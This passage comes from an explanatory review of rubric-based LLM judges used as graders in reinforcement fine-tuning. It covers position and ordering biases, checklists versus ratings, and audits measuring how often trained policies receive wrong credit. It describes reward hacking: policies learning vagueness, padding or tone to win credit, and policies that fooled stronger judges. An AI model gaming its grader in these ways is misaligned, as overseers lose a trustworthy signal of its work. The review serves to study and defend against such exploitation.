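Yamauchi and colleagues also measured how well a judge's five scores for the same answer agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Removing the criterion and descriptions from GPT-4o's prompt, but keeping the reference answer, lowered its correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591 but left its alpha at 0.91. Its errors grew but stayed just as repeatable, and repeatable errors don't average out in training. Running the vaguer rubric several times wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scores would still agree with each other.

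Asking GPT-4o to reason before scoring barely changed the correlation when the prompt contained all the material (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without), but raised it from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt contained none of it. The reasoning steps in a service's grader may therefore partly make up for a thin rubric, but in this experiment they fell far short of replacing a full one.

Yamauchi and colleagues also used EvalBiasBench, which pairs correct answers with answers designed to exploit judges' biases. They had GPT-4o write criteria intended to lower the scores of the biased answers. The criteria made scores more consistent (for GPT-4o, alpha rose from 0.839 to 0.865). For this benchmark, the paper reports only consistency, not whether the biased answers lost points, which would have been more useful evidence about exploitability.

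There is some evidence that describing the middle levels helps too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges prompts of increasing detail. The medium prompt for toxicity described only the two ends of the scale and included three scored examples. The longest described every level and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. From the medium prompt to the longest, the average error on toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.50 points, while the error on sentiment hardly changed (0.37 to 0.36). The human raters had also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, so detailed instructions may help more when a quality is harder to define. Because the longest prompt made all these changes at once, the gain may have come from the extra examples or the procedure rather than the level descriptions.

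Describing the middle levels could also matter more in training than it did on BiGGen Bench. The BiGGen answers came from three older models and probably varied widely in quality. A policy's answers to a single prompt may be much closer in quality, and descriptions of only the best and worst replies would then be less help in telling them apart. If the shop described only 10 and 0, for example, the judge would have to choose its own score for a reply that refuses the refund but offers no alternative, which the full scale puts at 4.

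Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested more detailed instructions on a yes/no task. The judges saw 600 answers to difficult exam questions, along with the verified solutions, and decided whether each answer was correct. The detailed prompt included strict rules, for example that one critical error makes the whole response false. It barely changed accuracy, which averaged 96.5 percent across all the designs, but false positives fell from 81.3 to 52.4 percent of the judges' errors. If the judge is wrong about 3.5 percent of answers under either prompt, false positives fall from about 2.8 to 1.8 percent of all answers, and false negatives rise from about 0.7 to 1.7 percent. Detailed instructions exchanged one kind of error for the other. (The correct verdicts came mostly from large majorities of the judges themselves, so the experiment would miss errors that nearly all of them shared.)

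### Reordering and relabelling the levels

A judge's scores can also change when the score descriptions keep their meaning. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a prompt that described scores 1 to 5 in ascending order and contained no reference answer. They then reordered the descriptions or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows GPT-4o's results on BiGGen Bench. The *flip rate* is the share of answers whose score changed, and Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement with people.

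| Change to the prompt | Flip rate | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.567 |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18.2% | 0.563 |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 0.575 |

Most flips were small. Scores that changed after the switch to descending order moved by about 1.2 points on average. The changes were not necessarily errors, since the new scores agreed slightly better with human scores than the old ones did. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, changed 46.2 percent of its scores when the order was reversed, yet their correlation with human scores rose from 0.509 to 0.522. A high flip rate shows that at least one of the two sets of scores contains many errors, but it doesn't show which set.

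Descending order improved the correlation for all five judges on BiGGen Bench, but for only three on FLASK, another collection with human scores. Letter grades raised the correlation for DeepSeek-V3 on both datasets. Roman numerals lowered it on both datasets for DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying descending order or letters and advise against random order, although random order gave GPT-4o its best result in the table. Most of the changes are below 0.03, and they vary too much between judges to support a general rule.

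A reference answer made a bigger difference. When the prompt included one labelled as worth 5, 45.5 percent of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench changed. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 in a single run without a reference to 0.605 with the reference and a majority vote over three runs. The vote may account for some of that gain, but Li, Dou and colleagues also found that top-score references consistently gave some of the best results without voting.

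References that scored between 1 and 4 were riskier than higher-scoring ones, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the answer they were grading a similar score. Li, Dou and colleagues had first noticed a similar effect in a grader for a financial assistant, where adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. Fine-tuning services encourage customers to include graded examples, so a customer who adds a mid-scale example should check whether other scores cluster around that example's score.

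### Preferred positions in a list

Choosing one of five described scores is much like answering a multiple-choice question, where language models are known to favour certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges do the same by showing six of them each answer with the score descriptions in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no positional preference would choose each position 20 percent of the time.

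On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last, 27.8 percent to 16.8, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias. If a rubric lists its levels from worst to best, Gemma's bias would favour high scores and GPT-OSS-20B's would favour low ones.

Xu and colleagues repeated this experiment with two, three, five and nine levels. They measured how strongly each judge preferred particular positions with Cramér's V, which is 0 if a judge chooses all positions equally often and 1 if it always chooses the same one. Gemma-3-27B had values of 0.172, 0.066, 0.114 and 0.220, respectively. Five of the six judges had their weakest preference at three or five levels. This is an argument against a nine-level scale, though the comparison doesn't show which number of levels gives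 the most accurate scores.

Changes to the prompt only partly reduced the preference. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and asking it to check the answer step by step reduced the preference's average strength by 8 percent. Writing the levels as continuous prose increased it by 21 percent. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale worked best, reducing it by 34 percent. This approach fits Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that the end points matter most, and avoids the mid-scale examples that pulled scores towards them in the experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues.

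Averaging over several orders works better than repeating one. Averaging over ten different orders brought the judges' scores closer to people's, and three orders achieved 70 percent of that gain. Ten readings in the same order achieved only 8 percent, because the judge made nearly the same choice each time. The gain was largest for judges with strong preferences. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with people's scores on the summaries rose by 0.083. In four of twelve comparisons, however, Xu and colleagues couldn't distinguish the gain from zero. Even three orders would triple the number of judge calls in a training job.

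The order of criteria also affects scores. In a second experiment, the judges rated stories on six criteria or summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt and no descriptions of the score levels. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, the average score for a criterion depended on its place in the list. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rated the stories' "engagement" 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. The largest difference between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

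The shop would face a similar risk if it put its ten criteria in one prompt. Judging each criterion in a separate call would avoid this problem. However, the experiment used ratings from 1 to 5, and the effect on yes/no verdicts could be smaller.

### Why an unstable score may not be exploitable

A customer would normally keep the same prompt throughout a training job, so the policy would be scored with only one of the two versions these experiments compare. GRPO ignores a score shift shared by the whole group, so the policy could exploit a judge's preference for a position only by producing replies that benefit from it more than others in the group.

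The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who ranked four answers to each prompt. On 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset, the answer that scored highest under the usual order was different from the one that scored highest on average over ten orders. Some of these changes probably only broke ties, because scores from a single order are nearly always whole numbers and averages over ten orders usually aren't. Reversals that favour different kinds of answers on different prompts would act mostly as noise.

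They would be more dangerous if they consistently favoured a feature that the policy could learn. For example, a judge might fall back on its preferred position when it is unsure. Suppose the shop lists its levels from 0 to 10 and the judge prefers the last position. A reply such as "I've looked into your payment and we'll take good care of you" leaves it unclear whether the customer will get a refund, so it should score 2. If the judge's uncertainty pushes it towards 10, training could reward vagueness. None of these experiments checked whether unclear answers benefit more than clear ones from a preferred position. The shop could check by scoring clear and vague replies with the levels listed in ascending and then descending order, but it would still need to train a model to find out whether the policy learns to exploit this bias.

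A judge can give stable scores and still be exploitable. The "Certainly" checker that Egashira and colleagues built, for example, would have had a flip rate of zero. Close agreement with people on a benchmark also offers limited protection, because the writers and models that produced the benchmark's answers had no incentive to score well with that judge.

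## Experiments on wording and on the number of criteria

The shop could make its vague rating more precise in two ways. It could keep the single score and add sentences explaining what "good and professional" means for a refund request, or it could replace the score with ten separate verdicts. Experiments often combine the two changes, because a ten-item checklist also contains far more information than a one-sentence rating. If the checklist does better, either the added detail or the separate verdicts could be the reason.

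### Saying more about the same quality

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested several judges on eight datasets with human ratings, using increasingly detailed prompts. The shortest prompt contained only a request for a general judgement of quality. The next named a criterion, such as coherence, and the longest added a full rubric with a definition and score anchors. They also scored quality without instructions by using *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. Detailed instructions improved agreement with the human ratings only slightly. Perplexity sometimes did better than prompting, especially on the quality of the writing.

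This seems to conflict with the result from Yamauchi and colleagues, whose judges' scores agreed much less with human scores when the criterion and level descriptions were removed. The results probably differ because the rubrics differed in how much they added to what the model had learned in training. Training data includes many discussions of coherence, so a definition adds little. The BiGGen Bench criteria were written by hand for each task and would be hard for a judge to infer. If this is right, the shop would gain little from defining "professional" at length and more from stating that staff may not promise exceptions.

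The perplexity result also suggests that a judge may be rating how natural a text looks to it, regardless of which quality the prompt names. A longer definition of that quality wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, come closer to isolating the wording. They had GPT-4o write yes/no checklists in six ways and gave them to eight judges: GPT-4o itself and seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The judges compared 885 pairs of answers and separately scored 250 single answers from 1 to 5. Each judge evaluated everything ten times.

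Two of the six methods differ mainly in how specific the items are. For a task asking for the derivative of $2x^2 + 5x$, the plain method produced items such as whether the response applies the power rule correctly. The "Specify" method, which prompted GPT-4o to consider possible answers, produced an item on whether the response simplifies the derivative to $4x + 5$. The two methods averaged similar numbers of items on the single-answer task, 4.9 for plain and 5.3 for Specify.

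GPT-4o judged best with the specific items on both tasks, and worst with the plain ones on single answers. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on single answers, but Gemma-2-9B did worse on them with the specific items than with any other method. Putting the expected answer into a criterion may help a judge that can't work it out alone, but it makes the rubric depend on that answer being right and complete.

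Clearer wording can also make judges agree with one another without making them agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports this for rubrics clarified without human scores to check against. For example, if the shop's rubric includes "handles the request well" and a model clarifies this as "states the outcome in the first sentence", different judges will give similar verdicts, but the shop's staff may have meant something else. A customer who tests the new wording by checking whether two judges agree would count this as an improvement.

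Agreement between judges can still be useful for filtering criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* also describes CalibratedRubric, a method that drops the criteria on which judges agree least. This raised agreement with human labels on the JudgmentBench benchmark. Dropping an ambiguous criterion, unlike inventing a meaning for it, can't introduce a requirement nobody wanted.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) varied the examples in a rubric, how far it was broken down, and how its verdicts were combined. The tasks were essay scoring and instruction following, on which trained people often disagree. *Agreement Without Alignment* summarises the results: representative examples and added context tended to help, while more complex rubrics hurt. The effect of adding detail therefore appears to depend on the kind of detail, with an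 example of a borderline reply likely to help and an extra subordinate clause likely to hurt.

There is much less evidence that more detailed rubrics make repeated scores more consistent. Murugadoss and colleagues averaged 20 scores for each item, which improves the comparison with human ratings but hides how much single scores vary. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was already very consistent when the rubric had little detail, so adding detail could not reduce the variance much.

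### Replacing a rating with a checklist

In *CheckEval*, the best-known test of splitting the judgment of a quality into more verdicts, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from dimensions such as fluency or relevance. People chose sub-dimensions and wrote a yes/no "seed question" for each. GPT-4o then added further questions and, in another pass, removed duplicates and questions that didn't fit. The score for a dimension was the share of questions that the judge answered with yes.

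They compared this with G-Eval, a 2023 method in which the judge gives each dimension one numeric score, usually from 1 to 5. G-Eval already scores fluency and relevance separately, so the comparison is between one rating per dimension and many verdicts per dimension. Twelve judges evaluated chatbot replies from Topical-Chat and 1,600 news summaries from SummEval. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings for some of the judges and the average for all twelve.

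| Judge | Summaries: G-Eval | Summaries: CheckEval | Chat: G-Eval | Chat: CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

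The checklist raised the correlation for all twelve judges on summaries and for ten on chat. But most of the average gain comes from judges that did badly with ratings. The three that did best on summaries with G-Eval gained only 0.01 to 0.03. GPT-4o gained 0.18, but under G-Eval it had done worse than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the G-Eval prompt suited GPT-4o poorly. SEEval, a rating method that asks the judge for an explanation before the rating, raised GPT-4o's correlation on summaries to 0.39 without a checklist.

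In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) repeat the suggestion that smaller judges need more precise rubrics. CheckEval's results offer some support, since the three largest open-weight models gained less on average than the smaller ones. But Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.01 on summaries and 0.03 on chat, so size is a poor predictor of how much a particular judge will gain.

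The larger effect was on agreement between judges. Krippendorff's alpha across all twelve judges rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the checklist on summaries, and from 0.06 to 0.45 on chat. This matters to customers who have to change judges, as OpenAI's customers will, but it is little evidence of what happens while one judge scores a whole training job.

This gain looks smaller with Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, which rose only from 0.34 to 0.45 on chat and from 0.50 to 0.54 among the three GPT models. The comparison may also be uneven, because agreement with the checklist may have been calculated over thousands of individual yes/no answers rather than over scores. That would explain why alpha and kappa are identical to two decimals for every group of judges using the checklist. It is easier to agree on whether every word is spelled correctly than on a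 score for fluency. However, in a separate check reported by Lee and colleagues, the change of format didn't explain the whole improvement.

"Variance" in *CheckEval* means variation between judges. Each judge scored each text once with random sampling turned off, so the experiment doesn't show that a checklist makes a single judge's scores more consistent across repeated runs.

To test whether the questions were sound, Lee and colleagues had three people fill in the checklist for 20 summaries. These people's scores correlated at 0.69 with the collection's original human ratings, and the scores from three large judges correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with the people's checklist scores. Part of the remaining disagreement between a checklist and human ratings may therefore come from the questions measuring something slightly different from the ratings, which a better judge wouldn't fix. These figures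 are rough because there were only 20 summaries, and probably too high because the summaries were chosen to cover a wide range of quality.

One of the paper's examples shows how a checklist might go wrong in training. In a chat about concerts, the chatbot had a note about a Creed concert so bad that four members of the audience sued. It replied that it had heard about this before and that "it was really cool". The checklist for naturalness gave this reply 0.88, because it passed seven of eight questions on things like grammar, jargon, repetition and consistent tone. Human raters had also given it full marks for naturalness, so the judge made no mistake by that standard. But almost any short, bland reply would pass those seven questions, much as the empty reply in the shop example gets credit for being under 150 words. Training on this dimension alone would do little to teach a policy to follow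 the conversation.

Other checklist methods appeared in the same year. Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) also report that *Check-Eval*, a different method despite the similar name, correlates better with human judgements than G-Eval. In TICK, by Jonathan Cook and colleagues, a language model writes a short checklist for each instruction. Furuhashi and colleagues credit TICK with showing that such checklists can improve correlation with human judgements, but they got mixed results when they tried its prompts.

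### When the judge still gives the overall score

A score can be computed from a checklist or only guided by it. CheckEval computes the score from the judge's verdicts on the checklist items. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the judge reads a checklist as guidance and then returns one number from 1 to 10. *Prosa* (2026), which evaluates chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, draws the same distinction and computes its scores from yes/no verdicts. Furuhashi and colleagues tested an intermediate design, in which judges marked every item yes, no or not applicable and then gave an overall verdict that was not calculated from those marks.

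On pairs of answers, using some checklist usually beat using none. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, although the smaller models improved only slightly. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the judges already consider much of what a checklist contains. (Without a checklist, the judges still wrote out their reasons before deciding.)

Using checklists only where a judge's ten verdicts disagreed with one another gave statistically significant improvements in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. These improvements occurred with all six methods for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, and with none for four of the other judges.

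Results were worse for single answers, which are closer to what a grader scores in fine-tuning. Using checklists selectively gave no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations. For every judge, at least one kind of checklist lowered agreement with people, and for four of the eight judges the plain checklist gave the lowest agreement.

The failure to find an improvement here is weak evidence that none exists, because the data covered only 250 answers to 50 tasks and the experts who rated the answers didn't agree closely. The reported correlation between the experts was 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues classed 43 of the 50 tasks as open-ended. Even a good checklist can't raise a judge's agreement with the experts very far when the experts disagree this much with each other.

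In one case, a checklist made a judgement worse. The task was to name the programming language of a short piece of C code. The experts gave one answer 5 out of 5, and so did Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist, but it gave the same answer a lower score with one. The checklist required the response to identify the `printf` function as characteristic of C and to recognise the conditional statement as typical of C-style languages, although the task required neither. A response that simply says "C" is correct but fails both items. The rubric therefore produces a false negative, and a policy trained against it would learn to add unrequested explanations.

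### The number of items

Two of the six methods in the same experiment changed the number of checklist items by having GPT-4o write half or one and a half times as many as the plain method. On single answers, the checklists averaged about 2.5 and 7.3 items. Neither length was reliably better. The longer checklists were best for Qwen2.5-32B and worst for Mistral-Small, and the shorter ones were best for Gemma-2-9B.

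CheckEval's results also suggest that the number of questions matters less than having the right ones. Leaving out the questions that GPT-4o added lowered the average correlation only from 0.48 to 0.46 on summaries and from 0.55 to 0.53 on chat, so the seed questions provided most of the benefit. When people removed a few leftover duplicates from the final list, Mistral-Large's correlation on summaries stayed the same to four decimal places.

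Having a model write additional criteria can also do harm. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search for sources and write long reports, found that agreement with people fell when a language model expanded the criteria and rose when the criteria included concrete examples. CheckEval's result may differ because Lee and colleagues limited the added questions to sub-dimensions that people had chosen. They did so because a model left to choose its own sub-dimensions confused coherence with fluency.

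Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to find which ones were harmful. In checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from people's, removing an item brought the scores closer about 40 percent of the time. Most of the changes were tiny, however, and random variation alone would make many items appear harmful, so this figure doesn't show that 40 percent of the items were bad. When the researchers read the items with the largest harmful effects, they considered more than 85 percent of them reasonable. Poor agreement with human scores is therefore a weak reason to delete a criterion that experts would endorse.

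None of these tests measured how well judges rank several answers of similar quality, which GRPO requires. More verdicts might help with this ranking even if they don't improve correlation across a mixed collection, because ten verdicts can separate answers that would all receive a 4 out of 5. They would help only if the extra distinctions matched real differences in quality.

### One call for each criterion, or one for all

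In a pilot, Lee and colleagues asked their questions separately and then in groups. They noticed no difference in performance, so they grouped related questions together to save money. Even with grouping, evaluating the 1,600 summaries cost about $22 with GPT-4o and $66 with GPT-4 Turbo. *Prosa* also puts all the criteria for a question into one call, so that the judge reads the conversation only once.

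*Agreement Without Alignment* summarises *Quantifying the Statistical Effect* differently, reporting that separate calls tended to improve agreement with people. In Sunkavalli's essay experiment, described earlier, separate calls roughly halved the correlation between sub-scores. These results needn't contradict the pilot, for which Lee and colleagues give no figures. Even with a halo effect, the total can correlate well with human ratings as long as the judge's general impression is usually right. The damage would appear on answers that make a good impression but fail one important criterion, such as the friendly reply with the forbidden promise, and would hardly affect an average over ordinary summaries.

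*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "whole-rubric" judging. In the paper's whole-rubric mode, judges read all the criteria together but still return a verdict on each. Those verdicts can then be weighted or combined under a rule that every criterion must hold, which a single holistic score doesn't allow. The shop could do the same with one call if its service let it pass all ten verdicts to its own code.

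### Yes, no and partly

Criteria can also differ in how many verdicts they allow. In *ResearchRubrics*, judges either chose between yes and no or had a third option for partial credit. Agreement with people, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two options and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. (F1 combines the share of a category's cases that the judge identifies with the share of its choices of that category that are correct, and macro F1 averages this over the categories.) *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit introduces ambiguity without helping to separate good answers from bad ones.

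The gap of nearly 20 points overstates the case for yes/no verdicts. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three, so much of the drop would occur even if the judges understood the criteria equally well. Yes/no verdicts may still be better, but this comparison can't show by how much.

Yes-or-no scoring also leaves the judge to decide whether a partly met criterion counts as met. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), in which models learn to write research plans, compared three judges with experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed with 89 to 98 percent of the experts' findings that a plan failed a rubric item, but with only 22 to 49 percent of their findings that a plan satisfied one. The paper suggests that the judges were stricter than the experts about partial fulfilment.

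False positives were between 2 and 11 percent and false negatives between 51 and 78 percent, so the signal $J$ lay between 0.11 and 0.47. A judge with a low false-positive rate on separate criteria can therefore still reject most of the work experts would accept. For the shop, the criterion "explains how to claim the credit" should specify whether a link to the help page is enough.

The same paper found that agreement also depended on what a criterion measured. When judges and experts compared pairs of plans, they agreed 78 to 84 percent of the time on which better addressed the requirements, but only 50 to 66 percent of the time on which was clearer to execute. Guessing would give about 50 percent if there were no ties. Splitting a rubric into separate criteria doesn't make a subjective quality such as clarity objective.

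### Whether precise wording leaves less room for surface cues

A direct test of exploitability would vary a surface cue and the rubric's level of detail independently, then measure whether a more detailed rubric reduces the cue's effect on the judge's scores.

Furuhashi and colleagues' experiment only partly tests whether checklists make judges harder to exploit. It used an extended version of LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each of LLMBar's original 419 pairs contains one answer that follows the instruction and another that doesn't but may look better, for example because its tone is more engaging. The extended version also includes pairs from other chat benchmarks. Most judges did worst without a checklist, which fits the idea that explicit criteria draw attention away from tone.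 But the main results pool the deceptive pairs with ordinary ones, and the two answers in a pair differ in content as well as style. The checklists could therefore have helped judges check content without making an engaging tone any less attractive to them.

A judge may miss a cue even when the rubric names it. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for evaluating with rubrics, reports separate results for length on the CHARM-100 dataset. The judge identified 70% of the answers labelled as brief but only 14% of those labelled as verbose. A holistic score would not have shown this weakness. A criterion against padding might therefore do little to discourage it, although a word count computed by a program would discourage it.

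The shop could run the direct test with its own replies. It would take some correct replies and some that break the refund rules, and write a second version of each that adds sympathy and reassurance but doesn't change what the reply promises. Staff would confirm that the additions don't improve the reply. The judge would then score both versions under the vague rating and under the detailed rubric. The shop could compare $\Delta/\sigma$ under the two, where $\Delta$ is the average rise in score from the added text and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores among ordinary replies to one prompt.

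Dividing by the standard deviation matters because GRPO does the same. Suppose the extra text adds 0.5 points to a 0–10 rating on which ordinary replies have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.025 to a 0–1 checklist score on which they have a standard deviation of 0.05. The push towards padding would be 0.5 standard deviations in both cases, even though the raw effect is twenty times smaller on the checklist, or half as large once both scores are on the same range. The shop should also look at the rule-breaking replies separately, because the worst result would be a warm tone causing the judge to score a forbidden promise above a correct refusal.

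## Audits of the credit that trained models wrongly receive

Unlike the experiments above, an audit starts with a policy that has already trained against a judge. Stronger judges then check the criteria that the training judge credited. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a detailed audit carried out at the data company Scale AI.

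### One judge for training and three for checking

The four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on medical or science questions from RubricHub, a dataset in which language models wrote a weighted rubric for each question. The runs differed only in subject and training judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then graded the same answers. The panel used the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from the judges.

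Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidates grade the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject to choose the two training judges. The table shows errors relative to the panel's majority vote, as shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: false positives | Medicine: false negatives | Science: false positives | Science: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
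| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Gupta and Joshi conclude from figures like these that rubric judges err mostly by accepting criteria that a response does not meet. Wrong acceptances do outnumber wrong rejections, but the judges also had more chances to make them, since the untrained model met only roughly 30 percent of the criteria by weight. If it also met about 30 percent by count, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted 7 percent of the unmet medical criteria and wrongly rejected 11 percent of the met ones. On the same assumption, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 15 percent of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 23 percent of the met ones in medicine, compared with 28 and 15 percent in science.

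### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge says it is met now but said it was unmet 25 steps earlier. The new credit counts as wrong if all three panel members reject it. The *exploitation rate* is the share of new credit that is wrong, by weight:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

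where the sums run over all the criteria for all the test prompts, $w_k$ is a criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if it is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

Suppose the shop's policy gains four yes verdicts on the weighted checklist, for offering store credit for the full price (3 points), giving the 30-day deadline as the reason (2), explaining how to claim the credit (1) and closing with an offer of help (1). All three panel members reject the deadline verdict, because the reply says only that the return period is over. Two of the three reject the store credit verdict, because the reply doesn't mention the full price. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. If a majority were enough, it would be 5/7, or 71 percent.

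Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

Some new credit would be wrong even if the policy learned nothing, because its answers vary and the judge still makes its usual mistakes. Under the same 30 percent estimate, about 31 percent of GPT-4o-mini's yes verdicts on the untrained model's answers were wrong in medicine, and about 44 percent in science. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are about 15 and 17 percent. The exploitation rates for GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, are not far above these error rates, so they are little evidence that the policy learned to exploit it. The rates for GPT-4o-mini are well above its error rates and rose during training.

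A rising rate can also mean that correct new credit is becoming rarer, which seems to be part of what happened in the weak medical run. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy did learn to meet more criteria, but mostly in the first half of training. On HealthBench, which neither run trained on, the weak run's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The strong run's score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

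Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so chance may explain some differences between runs. They did repeat the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't confined to small policies.

They also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers per question, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference, the *self-internalization gap*, shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the step where the panel's score peaked, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. In the same test, the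 untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics with them in its prompt, about twice what training achieved in the weak run.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found a weaker relationship between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. They trained Qwen3 models against up to twelve judges on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks with rubrics, and had frontier models score the results. On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the frontier models. Training with LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the frontier models, left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. So did training Qwen3 8B with itself as the judge, although it agreed fairly well with the frontier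 models.

Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and did not track errors during training. Their results fit the earlier finding by Egashira and colleagues that the kind of error matters as well as the number.

### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which the researchers say is in the range of agreement between human graders. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports calling it the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel members' range. When the panel overrules GPT-OSS-120B, an expert might agree with either, so some of the "wrong" credit in the strong runs may be disagreement between equally good graders.

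The paper treats its exploitation rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The rates are lower bounds relative to the panel, but they could be too high if all three members are stricter than experts. In addition, the experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for requiring unanimity. It compared four judges with human labels on whether answers had followed instructions. When all four agreed, they matched the human label 96.6 percent of the time, but on disputed cases a majority vote matched it only 69.5 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues found that requiring unanimity to reject matched expert judgments no better than single panel members did. However, they counted every split vote as a pass, while the 96.6 percent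 in *RubricEval* covers only unanimous cases.

Three judges can still make the same errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), errors by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found far more overlap in a sample of 84 errors, selected because one of its decision models, a cheaper alternative to language-model judges, had made them with high confidence. Language-model judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criterion's text clearly pointed to a different answer from the human label. If so, adding more judges would not reveal that the rubric's author meant something else.

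Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge meant to expose them.

### Three ways to get credit for an unmet criterion

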